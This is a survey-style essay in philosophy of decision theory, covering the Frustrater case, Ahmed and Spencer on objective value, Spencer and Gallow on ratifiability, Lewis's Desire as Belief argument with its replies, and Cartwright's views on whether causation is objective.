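Defenders of CDT have mostly distrusted intuitions about cases like this, as Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, acknowledges. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, suggests that the appeal of the envelope is just ordinary risk aversion. The envelope is a sure $40, while each box might be empty. Lara Buchak has developed a theory that lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Solomon supposes that she squares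 the probability of getting at least a certain amount. If her credence is one half that the Frustrater expected the envelope and one quarter that he expected each box, then a box guarantees nothing, has a probability of 0.75 of paying at least $50, and has a probability of 0.25 of paying a further $50:

Risk-weighted value of a box = 0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

This is less than 40, so she should take the envelope. Without the squares, the box would be worth 50. Causal decision theorists who approve of risk aversion can therefore recommend the envelope, and those who think risk aversion is irrational can reject the intuition too.

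The explanation covers only part of what Spencer and Wells claim. As the agent becomes confident that she will take the envelope, she becomes confident that each box holds $50. If her credence is 0.9 that the Frustrater expected the envelope and 0.05 that he expected each box, a box has a risk-weighted value of 45.25, which is again higher than the envelope's. Solomon accepts that his approach permits the envelope only for some credences and attitudes to risk. He replies that the only reason to insist on the envelope in every case is that people who take a box usually get less than $40, and causal decision theorists already reject that kind of reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

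### Why evidential decision theory conflicts with objective value

The argument from guidance assumes that actual value is the objective value of an option. A one-boxer might hope to find some other objective value that taking one box maximises. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that there isn't one, because EDT is incompatible with options having objective values at all. They rely on this principle:

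*If options have objective values, an agent may always choose an option if she is certain that it alone has the highest objective value.*

The agent who gave up the $10 on the far right is not an obvious counterexample, because she was only fairly confident about where it was. If an agent is certain that an option is best, and thinks there is some chance that she will choose it, then she will still be certain given that she chooses it. So the principle doesn't need a separate stability condition.

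*Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* considers three arguments that EDT violates the principle, and concludes that only one succeeds. The obvious argument uses Newcomb's problem, in which the agent is certain that taking both boxes is objectively better, but EDT forbids it. Ahmed and Spencer don't think this argument is enough. It has a gap, since it assumes that taking both boxes is objectively better, and a one-boxer who rejects actual value needn't agree.

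The next argument appeals to Expectationism, which connects the value that guides a rational choice with the agent's expectation of objective value. Spencer and Wells think this argument fails too, because an evidential decision theorist can reply to it. They show that both causal and evidential expected value can be written as expectations of actual value. Causal expected value is what the agent expects an option's actual value to be, and evidential expected value is what she expects it to be *given that she takes the option*. The claim that rational agents maximise expected objective value doesn't determine which of these expectations to use.

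The argument that Ahmed and Spencer accept is that objective value is always "Newcombizable". In other words, whatever objective value is, it can figure in a problem with the structure of Newcomb's. A simple construction shows why this is plausible. It needs only two possible worlds:

1. Take any quantity that somebody proposes as the objective value of options. If it is objective, it depends on what the world is like and not on the agent's credences.
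2. Find a possible world where she takes option X, and where X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.
3. Find another where she takes option Y, and where X is worth 11 and Y is worth 10.
4. Let her have a credence of one half in each of these worlds, and none in any other. This doesn't change the values, because they don't depend on her credences.
5. She is now certain that X is better than Y, by exactly 1.
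6. But if she takes X, she is in the world where it is worth 1, and if she takes Y, she is in the world where it is worth 10. So EEV(X) = 1 and EEV(Y) = 10, and according to EDT she must take Y.

The construction assumes that the objective value of the option she takes is the value of what then happens, which is hard to deny. It also assumes that somebody could choose the better option in a poor world and the worse option in a rich one. Kment's account rules this out in a deterministic world, because only the option the agent takes has objective value there, but this also means that no option in such a world is better than another.

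The fourth step is the most tempting to resist. Ahmed once suggested to Spencer and Wells a way to resist it, using a quantity they call *e-actual value*. An option's actual value is the news value it would have if we told the agent all the facts that her choice doesn't influence. Its e-actual value is the news value it would have if we told her only the facts that her choice is no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so we don't tell her the contents, and taking one box has the highest e-actual value. EDT never forbids an agent to take an option she is certain has the highest e-actual value, because each option's news value is an average of its possible e-actual values, with the same weights for every option.

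But e-actual value depends on what the agent believes. Suppose again that three boxes hold $0, $9 and $10, and that she doesn't know which of the outer boxes holds the $10. If she thinks her choice is no evidence of where it is, we can tell her, and the box with $10 is best. Now suppose she thinks she is very slightly intuitive, so that choosing an outer box is slight evidence, for her, that the box holds the $10. We can no longer tell her where the $10 is. Each outer box is then worth only a little over $5, so the box with $9 is best. A tiny change in her opinion of herself has changed which option is "objectively" best, even though the boxes' contents are the same. Spencer and Wells also find it clear that in the Frustrater case, if box A holds $100, the agent objectively ought to take it, but the envelope has the highest e-actual value.

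### What each side has to give up

Ahmed and Spencer agree that EDT and objective value are incompatible, but they draw opposite conclusions. One is inclined to deny that options have objective values, and the other to reject EDT. Their joint paper takes no side. Ahmed is probably the one who keeps EDT, since Spencer and Wells describe him as a committed one-boxer.

Without objective values, we can't say that the doctor objectively ought to have given drug C. An evidential decision theorist can say instead that C had the highest news value relative to the evidence of somebody who knew how the drugs worked. For most purposes this is nearly as good, since it explains why the doctor should listen to a pharmacist who has seen the test results.

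It is less satisfying in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the opaque box but isn't allowed to speak. She knows he hopes she will take both boxes, whether he sees the million or nothing. According to EDT, she should take both boxes if he tells her what he sees, but only the opaque box if he keeps quiet. If objective values exist, this is easy to criticise, because the friend can see which option is better. If they don't exist, he merely has different evidence, and she can say that she has to act on her own. But most of us consult better-informed people because we think they are closer to knowing what we really ought to do, and we can't explain it that way without objective values.

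Giving up EDT also has a drawback, because the agent then has to take both boxes while almost certain that she will leave with $1,000. The principle about certainty has an unwelcome consequence for Suzie, who bets on whether the distant past determined that she would lower her hand. If Lewis is right about counterfactuals, she is certain that Bet 1 has the higher actual value. So if actual value is objective value, the principle permits her to take Bet 1, which she is certain to lose. A causal decision theorist who finds this absurd can reject either the principle or Lewis's way of working out what she would have won.

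### Spencer against graded ratifiability

Spencer has since used a similar principle against rival versions of causal decision theory. In a paper from 2023, *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, he defends what he calls Knowingly:

*If you know that you will choose an option, and you know that it is better than every other option, then you may choose it.*

His target is a family of theories that try to deal with cases where CDT's advice changes as the agent makes up her mind. An older theory of this kind says that she should choose an option that is *ratifiable*, meaning it still has the highest causal expected value given that she chooses it. Brian Skyrms found a problem for that theory. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells, J, K and L. If he expected her to choose J, he put $1 under J and nothing under the others. If he expected K, he put $9 under K and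 $10 under L, and if he expected L, he put $9 under L and $10 under K. Only J is ratifiable, because someone who expects to choose K thinks L would be better, and vice versa. But it seems silly to insist on $1 when either of the other shells would probably yield $9.

David James Barnett, J. Dmitri Gallow and Abelard Podgorski have therefore proposed theories on which ratifiability comes in degrees. For a choice between two options, they ask how much better each would look than the other if the agent were to choose it. Write U with a subscript x for causal expected value given that she chooses x:

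R(x, y) = Uₓ(x) − Uₓ(y)

If R(x, y) is larger than R(y, x), she should choose x. Spencer calls this rule MaxRat.

In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow reports Spencer's objection using the example of Amelia, who must choose between two envelopes, a and b. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take a, he put $1 in a and nothing in b. If he predicted that she would take b, he put $2 in b and nothing in a. She is certain that he predicted correctly. If she takes a, it is $1 better than b, and if she takes b, it is $2 better than a. So according to MaxRat, she must take b.

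Suppose Amelia knows that she will take a, perhaps because she has firmly resolved to and always keeps her resolutions. She can work out that a holds $1 and b is empty, so she knows that she will take the best option. MaxRat still forbids her to take a. Orthodox CDT allows it if she is confident enough that she will take a. If she is 80% sure, the causal expected value of a is 0.8, and the causal expected value of b is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4.

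### Gallow's reply

Gallow agrees that MaxRat conflicts with Knowingly, and he gives up Knowingly. His main reply is that Spencer and orthodox causal decision theorists have to give it up as well.

Casey also has two envelopes. If his fairy godmother predicted that he would take c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put a much larger sum in d and nothing in c. Gallow makes the sum $1/ε, where ε is the small credence that Casey has in taking d. Let ε be 0.01, so that the larger prize is $100. Casey is 99% sure that he will take c, and certain that the prediction was correct:

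CEV(c) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

CEV(d) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

According to orthodox CDT, Casey must take d. The difference in expected value here is only a cent, but if the larger prize were $1,000, d would be worth $10 and the difference would be much larger. Spencer's own theory gives the same advice. It requires an option if that option has the higher causal expected value now and would still have it given that the agent chose it. Option d meets the second condition because, given that Casey takes it, d is worth $100 and c is worth nothing.

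But suppose that Casey does take c, and that being 99% sure he will, on excellent evidence, is enough for him to know it. He can then infer that c holds $1 and d is empty, so he knows that he will choose the best option, even though that choice is irrational according to both theories.

Gallow argues that any reason to doubt that Casey can know what he will do before he does it is an equally good reason to doubt it about Amelia. But Spencer has a principle that separates the two cases: you can't know that one option is better than another if your expectation of the other's value is higher. Casey can't know that c is better than d, because his expectation of d is higher, but Amelia can know that a is better, because her expectation of a is higher.

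Gallow thinks this confuses two meanings of "expect". Suppose you are sure that Grant is 6 feet tall and 99.9% sure that Emilia is 5 feet tall, with a 0.1% chance that a ray gun has made her 2,000 feet tall. Your mathematical expectation of Emilia's height is almost 7 feet. But you don't expect her to be taller than Grant in the ordinary sense, and if no ray gun has enlarged her, you can know that she isn't. This seems right, and it suggests a simpler counterexample to any principle that links knowledge to choice. People can know that they won't need insurance and still be wise to buy it, because there is a small probability that what they know is false.

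Gallow's point also causes trouble for Spencer and Wells, who hold that an agent with stable access to a value must maximise it, and apply this to both actual value and causal expected value. If Casey can know that c is the better envelope, he has stable access to both values. He knows that c has the higher actual value, and would be surer of this if he took c. He also knows that d has the higher causal expected value, which would be even higher if he took d. So their view requires him to take c and also requires him to take d. Spencer and Wells can avoid this by adopting Spencer's principle about expectations, or by requiring certainty instead of knowledge.

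Demanding certainty seems the better option, and it leaves the argument against EDT intact. Gallow's examples show only that it can be irrational to take an option you know, but aren't certain, is best. The agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that taking both boxes pays more. When an agent is certain that one of two options has the higher actual value, and gives herself some chance of choosing either, orthodox CDT, Spencer's theory and MaxRat all recommend that option, but EDT sometimes forbids it.

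### A case that combines both problems

Spencer's theory and Gallow's both try to justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope from the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), describe a case that defeats both theories. There are two boxes and an envelope as before, but the boxes now hold $200 between them, and the agent has the extra option of paying $20 for the envelope, which she could take for nothing. A second predictor added $40 to the envelope and $40 to each box if he expected her to pay.

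| | Predictors expected A | Expected B | Expected envelope, free | Expected her to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should see no point in paying for what she can have free. If she also takes the envelope when facing the Frustrater, she should want it here too, because whichever box she takes will probably be empty. So it seems she should take the envelope without paying. But EDT recommends paying, which has an evidential expected value of 60, compared with 40 for taking the envelope free, and orthodox CDT recommends taking one of the boxes. No weighted average of evidential and causal expected value ranks the free envelope first.

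Gallow's theory recommends taking a box, because the box is $40 worse than the envelope given that she takes the box, but the envelope is $60 worse than either box given that she takes the envelope. In the original case, the envelope would have been only $10 worse. This difference is odd, because doubling the money doesn't change how likely the predictor is to have emptied the box she chooses. Spencer's theory avoids that result but recommends paying the $20.

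You can avoid the problem by rejecting either of the original judgments. A committed one-boxer can pay for the envelope, and an orthodox causal decision theorist can take a box and expect to find it empty.

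## Can desiring something be the same as believing it good?

Few people can match the morally perfect agent with the boxes of medicine, because they are unsure what is good. But they could instead aim to want each thing as strongly as they believe it would be good. If goodness is a matter of fact, someone who did this would want the right things whenever her beliefs about goodness were true. The philosopher Graham Oddie describes this match as harmony between a person's desires and her value judgments. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, points out that harmony is an attractive ideal even for people who think that beliefs about goodness often fail to motivate anyone.

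Lewis argued that a rational person can't stay in harmony, because ordinary learning would disturb it. He was defending David Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act unless they serve some desire. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), he answers an opponent who describes a hiring decision. Neiss is your old friend, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You grit your teeth and vote for Meane, because you believe it would be good, all things considered, if he got the job. The opponent concludes that a belief about goodness has made you act against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are cold. You want to hire the best candidate, even though you feel no enthusiasm about it.

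The example can't show whether the state that moved you was a desire, a belief or both at once, so Lewis turned to decision theory, which represents beliefs and desires with numbers. Lewis's result matters to Hume's followers as well as his opponents. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a follower of Hume can agree that rational people desire what they believe good, while insisting that the belief and the desire are separate states. A subjectivist might agree too, if by "good" she means whatever would satisfy her considered desires. But if Lewis is right, a believer in objective goodness has to accept that an ideal agent would either be irrational or have desires that don't match her beliefs about what is good.

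### Lewis's proof

Let A be any proposition, such as "Meane gets the job", and let Å (read "A-halo") be the proposition that A would be good. Desire as Belief is the thesis that a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as she believes Å:

EEV(A) = C(Å)

The left side is the evidential expected value of A, on a scale from 0 to 1 so that it can match a credence. Someone who is 70% confident that Meane's getting the job would be good should value his getting it at 0.7. The equation has to hold for every proposition and in every rational state of mind, so it must still hold after that person learns something new.

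Lewis's first proof used evidence that shifts a person's credences without making her certain of anything. He gave a simpler one in *Desire as Belief II*, from 1996, which goes like this:

1. Before she learns anything, EEV(A) = C(Å), by Desire as Belief.
2. Suppose she learns that A is true. Her new credence in Å is her old credence in Å given A, or C(Å | A). By Desire as Belief, the value she now gives A must equal this.
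3. But learning A doesn't change its evidential expected value. That value was already an average of outcomes weighted by their probability given A, and wiping away the mud outside A a second time removes nothing.
4. So the two values are equal, and C(Å | A) = C(Å). In other words, A must be no evidence about whether A is good.
5. This independence must hold in every rational state of mind, but it is easy to learn something that destroys it.

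To see how the last step works, suppose somebody else is now making the appointment. You don't know whether Meane will get the job or whether it would be good if he did, and you think all four combinations are equally likely:

| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meane doesn't get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Your credence that hiring Meane would be good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given that he gets the job, so independence holds. A reliable colleague then tells you that the dean will block Meane only if hiring him would be good. This rules out only the bottom right cell, where he is blocked and hiring him would not be good, so your credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3. You are now 2/3 confident that hiring him would be good. But given that he gets the job, your credence is still 1/2, because the message ruled out neither cell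 in the top row.

This example shows the clash without relying on independence. The value you give to Meane's getting the job depends only on the top row, so it is still 1/2, but your belief that it would be good has risen to 2/3.

A sensible dean causes the same trouble as the peculiar one who blocks only good appointments. Learning that he approves only good appointments rules out the top right cell, which raises your credence that appointing Meane would be good to 2/3, and your credence in this given that Meane gets the job to 1. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) use a third message, that A and Å aren't both true. If you started out 90% confident that hiring Meane would be good and, independently, 10% confident that he would be hired, the message would leave you 89% confident that hiring him would be good, but certain that it isn't good if it happens. Because the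 gaps can be this large, Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, think that weakening the thesis so that desire only has to be roughly equal or proportional to belief doesn't help.

Desire and belief can still match at a particular moment, but the match would be very fragile. Williams thinks a defender of Desire as Belief should question whether messages like these could ever be *all* that a person learns. He doubts that we can receive purely factual information without changing any opinion about goodness. Perhaps a rational person who heard about the dean would also reconsider how good it would be to hire Meane, until her belief and desire matched again. But people often learn that someone with good judgment has approved of something. A believer in objective goodness has particular reason to let people take such news at face value, because she thinks other people can know better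 than she does what is good.

### Using causal expected value instead

The third step of the proof depends on measuring desire by evidential expected value. In Newcomb's problem, if an undecided agent learns that she will take both boxes, the causal expected value of doing so falls from 501,000 to 11,000, but the evidential expected value stays at 11,000.

Lewis was a two-boxer, so his use of evidential value here is surprising. Hájek and Pettit explain that he thought causal decision theory determines which acts to choose, while evidential decision theory measures how desirable it would be for something to be true. This distinction has some plausibility. Williams imagines someone who wakes up the next day having forgotten what she chose. If she cares only about money, she will hope she took one box.

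Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that someone who believes in Desire as Belief can escape Lewis's proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. They object to separating what is desirable from what we should choose. It does seem odd that you could rationally prevent something you desire, all things considered, when bringing it about is entirely in your power. If causal expected value measures desire, the third step fails. They also suggest that Lewis's proof might apply only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory might be unable to express his opponents' view.

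Causal value does much better in the hiring example. Suppose hiring Meane is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. After the message about the peculiar dean, a third of your credence is on "Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good if he did". When you suppose counterfactually that he gets it, this third moves to a world where he gets it and it is good. The causal expected value is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which matches your belief.

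Williams replies that the problem comes back if we change the proof slightly. The revised proof uses a second agent, who doesn't learn A but has the credences that the first agent would have on counterfactually supposing A. Supposing A twice is no different from supposing it once, so A has the same causal expected value for both agents. If Desire as Belief holds for both, then counterfactually supposing A must leave the probability of Å unchanged. Whether this is a problem depends on how we work out probabilities under a counterfactual supposition. Causal decision theorists have proposed several methods, and Williams goes through three.

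Some use objective chances, so that the probability of an outcome, supposing A, is the agent's estimate of its chance given A. If she knows the chances, the chance of Å must equal its chance given A. If we read the four quarters in the table as chances, the example works as before, as long as chances could change the way your credences did. A believer in objective goodness might deny that goodness is a matter of chance, so that the chance of Å is always 0 or 1. But whether hiring Meane is good, all things considered, depends partly on what it leads to, which may well be a matter of chance.

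Other causal decision theorists divide the possibilities into causal hypotheses, each a full account of how things depend on what the agent does. The agent works out the probability of an outcome given A under each hypothesis, and averages the results. If she is certain of one hypothesis, her causal and evidential values are the same, so Lewis's original proof applies to her.

Desire as Belief holds under the third method, imaging, which slides the mud. Let Å be the counterfactual "if A were so, things would be good", and assume, with Stalnaker, that there is always a single nearest world where A is true. Each bit of mud slides to that world. Å is true where the mud starts exactly when things are good where it lands. Å is also true where the mud lands exactly when things are good there, because a world where A is true is its own nearest such world. So sliding never changes how much mud lies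 on Å. This supports what Collins said about sliding and wiping.

Williams objects that imaging is a bad guide to action. On some leading theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and one that Williams himself has defended, it is true that if we tossed a fair coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which he tosses a coin a very large number of times. If it always lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse, you get one sweet. If the chance of all heads is one in N, you should refuse if hell is more than about N times as bad as a sweet is good. But imaging gives no weight to hell, because it isn't what *would* happen, so imaging implies that you should play however bad hell is. John Hawthorne has described cases in which, on such theories, we can be certain that something would happen although its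 chance is only one third. The devil could use these to build a game that you would probably lose but that, according to imaging, you should still play.

A defender of imaging could look for a better theory of counterfactuals, on which our confidence that something would happen always equals its estimated chance. But Williams argues that this equation leads to contradictions much like the one Lewis found. Believers in objective goodness face a further problem. If Å is a counterfactual, then whether an untaken option would be good depends on what it would have led to, and Hájek doubts that there are facts about that.

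### Is the proof sound?

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, thinks Lewis's proof fails even if we measure desire by evidential value. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good, and trivially false that not-H would be good. By Desire as Belief, H therefore has a value of 1 and not-H has a value of 0. The evidential value of A is an average of the values of the different ways A could be true, and Campbell derives from this that it equals C(H | A), the agent's credence that a good state of affairs obtains given A. But by Desire as Belief it also equals C(Å), so:

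C(Å) = C(H | A)

On this account, someone's credence in Å is a credence conditional on A. Learning A can't change it, so independence can never fail. Campbell concludes that Lewis begs the question when he treats A and Å as two separate, overlapping propositions, as in the four-cell table.

This is a strange way to rescue the thesis, because Lewis can accept the derivation and use it as another argument for his conclusion. If Å is a proposition like any other, you can learn that either A or Å is true, which raises your credence in Å from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves C(H | A) at 1/2. Campbell's equation therefore fails in the same example. Lewis had argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition's probability always equals a given conditional probability.

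Campbell anticipates this, and replies that it would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that Lewis's 1976 result is controversial. That result was about sentences like "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". Some philosophers, including Dorothy Edgington, avoid it by denying that such sentences state facts. But if we treat "it would be good if Meane got the job" in the same way, it doesn't state a fact either, and objectivists would have to give up the claim that such sentences can be objectively true.

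### Do we still desire what we already have?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the third step, which they call Invariance and which holds that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. They point out that in Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, which Lewis used, the value of a proposition is usually read as how welcome the news of its truth would be. Something you already know isn't news, so its value is zero. They quote Socrates, who claims in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't already have.

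Suppose that surviving the day is 100 units better for you than not surviving. Jeffrey sets the scale so that a trivial truth, such as "I will survive or I won't", is worth 0. The values of surviving and not surviving, weighted by their probabilities, must then add up to 0:

| Your credence that you will survive | Value of surviving | Value of not surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +50 | −50 |
| 0.99 | +1 | −99 |

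The difference is always 100, but news of your survival is worth less as you become more confident of it. Others besides Lewis have missed the conflict. According to Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, both Jeffrey and James Joyce accept a thesis that implies Invariance.

If desires change like this, then by Desire as Belief so must beliefs about goodness. Someone who thinks goodness is objective will find it odd that survival seems less good to you as you become more confident of it. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers assigned to goodness change, because the zero point moves with the agent's expectations. The ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed and objective. They compare goodness to length and temperature, where the numbers represent comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than".

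This is a good answer for the survival case, but a moving zero point doesn't remove the mismatch in the hiring example. Suppose that Meane not getting the job is worth 1/2 on the original scale, whether or not hiring him would be good. Each row of the table is then worth 1/2 on average, both before and after you hear about the dean's habit of blocking good appointments, so the zero point doesn't move. The value you give to hiring Meane doesn't change either, but you still become more confident that hiring him would be good. Rejecting Invariance therefore blocks Lewis's derivation of the contradiction but doesn't make Desire as Belief true. To make it true, Bradley and Stefánsson also let the content of "A is good" change as the agent learns.

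Lewis argued that his opponents were committed to Invariance because a completely specific possibility includes a full account of what is good, so when we value it we just follow that account. He imagined that pain is the only good thing and that we are all about to be in excruciating and everlasting pain. He said he had to value this possibility highly, though he gave it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that his argument requires possibilities that include claims about their own goodness, and that someone can believe it would be good if it rained tomorrow without believing in such possibilities.

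Bradley and List avoid such claims by treating a possible world as a pair consisting of its ordinary facts and its facts about value. If an agent's credence in each pair is her credence in its ordinary facts multiplied by her credence in its facts about value, then learning ordinary facts never changes her opinions about value. Independence then holds permanently, and Desire as Belief and Invariance are consistent, provided that A is purely factual and Å is purely about value. Messages about deans who block or approve good appointments combine the two kinds of fact, so learning them doesn't count as learning ordinary facts.

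This version suits someone who thinks we know the basic moral truths by reflection alone. It is much less attractive to a realist who treats ordinary facts, such as people's considered approval, as evidence about goodness. It also leaves out most of what we call good in everyday life, because that depends on ordinary facts. Whether it would be good to hire Meane, for example, depends on how he would behave. Bradley and List think the most defensible version of Desire as Belief applies only to complete descriptions of the ordinary facts. They also accept that when what is true correlates with what is good, someone who keeps the thesis has to give up Invariance.

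### Goodness that depends on the speaker

Lewis's proof assumes that Å stays the same proposition while the agent's state of mind changes. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. They require only that, for each state of mind, the agent's credence in some proposition equals her desire for A. After you hear about the dean, the words "it would be good if Meane got the job" might express a new proposition in which you have credence 1/2.

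This happens automatically on some views in metaethics. On simple subjectivism, for example, "A is good" is about the attitudes of whoever says it. Hájek and Pettit argue that it also happens on many expressivist theories, on which calling something good expresses approval of it instead of describing it. Tying goodness to the speaker's actual values doesn't prevent this, because the standard still changes if her attitudes actually change.

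Lewis considered this solution and thought it was too easy. However strongly someone desires A, she will nearly always believe some proposition to exactly that degree, but that is no reason to call it the proposition that A is *objectively* good. The solution also faces the Moral Twin Earth problem that two people who seem to disagree about what is good may both be speaking truly. Even a person who changes her mind doesn't reject what she said before. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to argue about. But neither this suggestion nor Plunkett and Sundell's account of disputes over words gives them a shared question about goodness to answer.

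Objectivists may be more interested in what Hájek and Pettit say about "right". Suppose that goodness is objective and that the right option for a person is the one with the highest expected goodness, given her own credences. Whether giving drug B is right for the doctor then depends on her state of mind, much as the subjective ought does. Her belief that an option is right can vary with her desire for it without conflicting with Lewis's proof, while the goodness of relieving pain doesn't depend on what she thinks.

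But a belief of this kind contains very little information. An ideally rational doctor who knows her own credences can work out which drug has the highest expected goodness, so she is certain that B is right and that A and C are not. If she desired each option as strongly as she believed it right, her desire to give A would be no stronger than her desire to give a fourth drug that would certainly make the patient worse. Her desires need to reflect how good she expects each option to be, not just which is best.

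### Desire as expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson give an example to show that goodness must come in degrees. You are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob when they both fall overboard. You are 95% confident that it would be good to save Ann, and equally confident about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one. By Desire as Belief, your credence that it would be good to save both should be about 190%, which is impossible. If six friends had fallen in and you cared equally about each, you could be no more than about 17% confident that it would be good to save any one of them. Using causal expected value doesn't help, because saving two people also *causes* about twice as much good as saving one.

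We could let goodness come in degrees too, replacing Å with a separate proposition for each level of goodness that A might have. Lewis's argument also applies to this version, so Bradley and Stefánsson again rely on the content of these propositions changing as the agent learns.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, has a simpler suggestion. A rational person desires something to the degree that she expects goodness from it:

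EEV(A) = Σ g × C(the world is good to degree g | A)

This is the usual formula for evidential expected value with goodness in place of desire, so it is consistent with decision theory. It handles the case of Ann and Bob easily, since worlds in which both survive are better than worlds in which only one does. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it, because they disagree only about whether people's desires are ultimately what makes a world good, as Humeans believe.

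Lewis called a closely related thesis Desire by Necessity. It says that the value of A is the agent's credence, given A, that something objectively good happens. Campbell describes it as a strong form of anti-Humeanism, because all rational agents would ultimately want the same thing. Lewis did not try to refute it, and only denied that it was the kind of anti-Humeanism he was discussing. Huw Price had proposed that the value of A is C(Å | A), how good the agent would think A was if she learned that it was true. Lewis replied that this was Desire by Necessity in another form, which is hardly an objection for somebody who believes in a single objective good.

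If the scale has a fixed zero point, this thesis needs no change in what "good" means. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that if the scale resets to zero whenever something stops being news, "good to degree 50" must apply to different worlds before and after the reset. An objectivist can accept this because the ranking of worlds stays the same, just as the ranking of temperatures does when we switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so the thesis may not be as safe as Lewis thought.

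An objectivist gives up the link between desire and beliefs about particular things. Broome's formula uses beliefs about how good whole worlds are, but as Williams notes, it is natural to want more. We would like to say that believing it would be good to give this money to charity is itself a reason to want to give it. After you hear about the peculiar dean, you are 2/3 confident that hiring Meane would be good, but by Broome's formula you should value the hire at only 1/2.

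The formula also has a causal version, in which the agent supposes A counterfactually instead of treating it as news. Suppose that the appointment is yours to make after all, that leaving the post empty is certainly worth 0.6, and that a reliable person tells you that either you will hire Meane or it would be good to. Hiring him is worth 1/2 on the evidential version and 2/3 on the causal version, so you should leave the post empty according to the first and hire him according to the second. Even if you wanted only what is objectively good, you might still not know whether to hire him.

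## Is causation a fact about the world or part of an agent's point of view?

Causal decision theory seems more objective than evidential decision theory, because a drug's effect on pain doesn't depend on what the doctor expects it to do, while the news value of giving it depends on what she already knows. This contrast assumes that causal links exist independently of anyone's decisions, which some philosophers doubt.

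Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, raise the doubt by asking why, if A causes B, it normally makes sense for someone who wants B to do A. Is it rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or does A count as causing B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B? They model the question on Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them.

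Objectivists about causation think that if doing A is a rational way to get B, that is because A causes B. Subjectivists explain causation in terms of rational action instead. They think "A causes B" roughly means that doing A is a good way to get B. A subjectivist can agree that rational people follow causal decision theory in ordinary life, but since he treats the theory as an account of what "cause" means, he can't use it to settle disputes about what is rational.

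### Insurance and long life

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) argues that causation is a fact about the world, because whether a strategy works doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. Her first example is a letter from TIAA, a company that sells life insurance to college teachers. TIAA's customers live longer on average than people who insure with ordinary commercial companies, but the company admitted that buying a policy wouldn't lengthen her life. She also describes canal builders who discovered that spraying oil on swamps stops the spread of malaria, while burying contaminated blankets does not.

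The simplest test says that S is an effective strategy for G if P(G | S) is greater than P(G). A TIAA policy passes this test, so the test is wrong. Cartwright's remedy is to hold fixed the other causes of G. If each K is one possible combination of those causes, S is effective when:

Σ P(G | S & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K)

Among people with the same health and habits, policyholders live no longer than anyone else, so buying a policy fails this test.

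To use the formula, we have to know which factors to hold fixed. Cartwright illustrates the problem with the graduate school at Berkeley, which faced accusations of discrimination because it rejected a larger share of women than of men. Some invented numbers show how this could happen without any department favouring men:

| | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
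| Popular department | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Less popular department | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 100 | 68 |

Suppose a university admits women at a lower rate than men overall, but each department admits them at the same rate. The gap arises because women apply more often to the department that rejects most people. This seems a reasonable defence against a charge of discrimination, and researchers found a similar pattern at Berkeley. Now suppose the gap disappeared when we sorted applicants by how well they roller-skate. Nobody would accept that as a defence, because skating doesn't affect admission. The probabilities could look alike in both cases, so we need causal knowledge to tell them apart. Cartwright concludes that if it is an objective matter which strategies work, causal laws must be objective too.

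Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, stood by this conclusion but said her argument for it "was no good". A strategy can fail even when the causal law is true. California cut class sizes statewide to raise reading scores, but it needed so many extra teachers and classrooms at once that poor teaching and facilities cancelled out the benefit. A strategy can also succeed without the causal law. When her husband, Stuart Hampshire, was deciding whether to leave Oxford for a job at Stanford, he told her he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She says he was right, because he would have bought it by becoming a professor in California.

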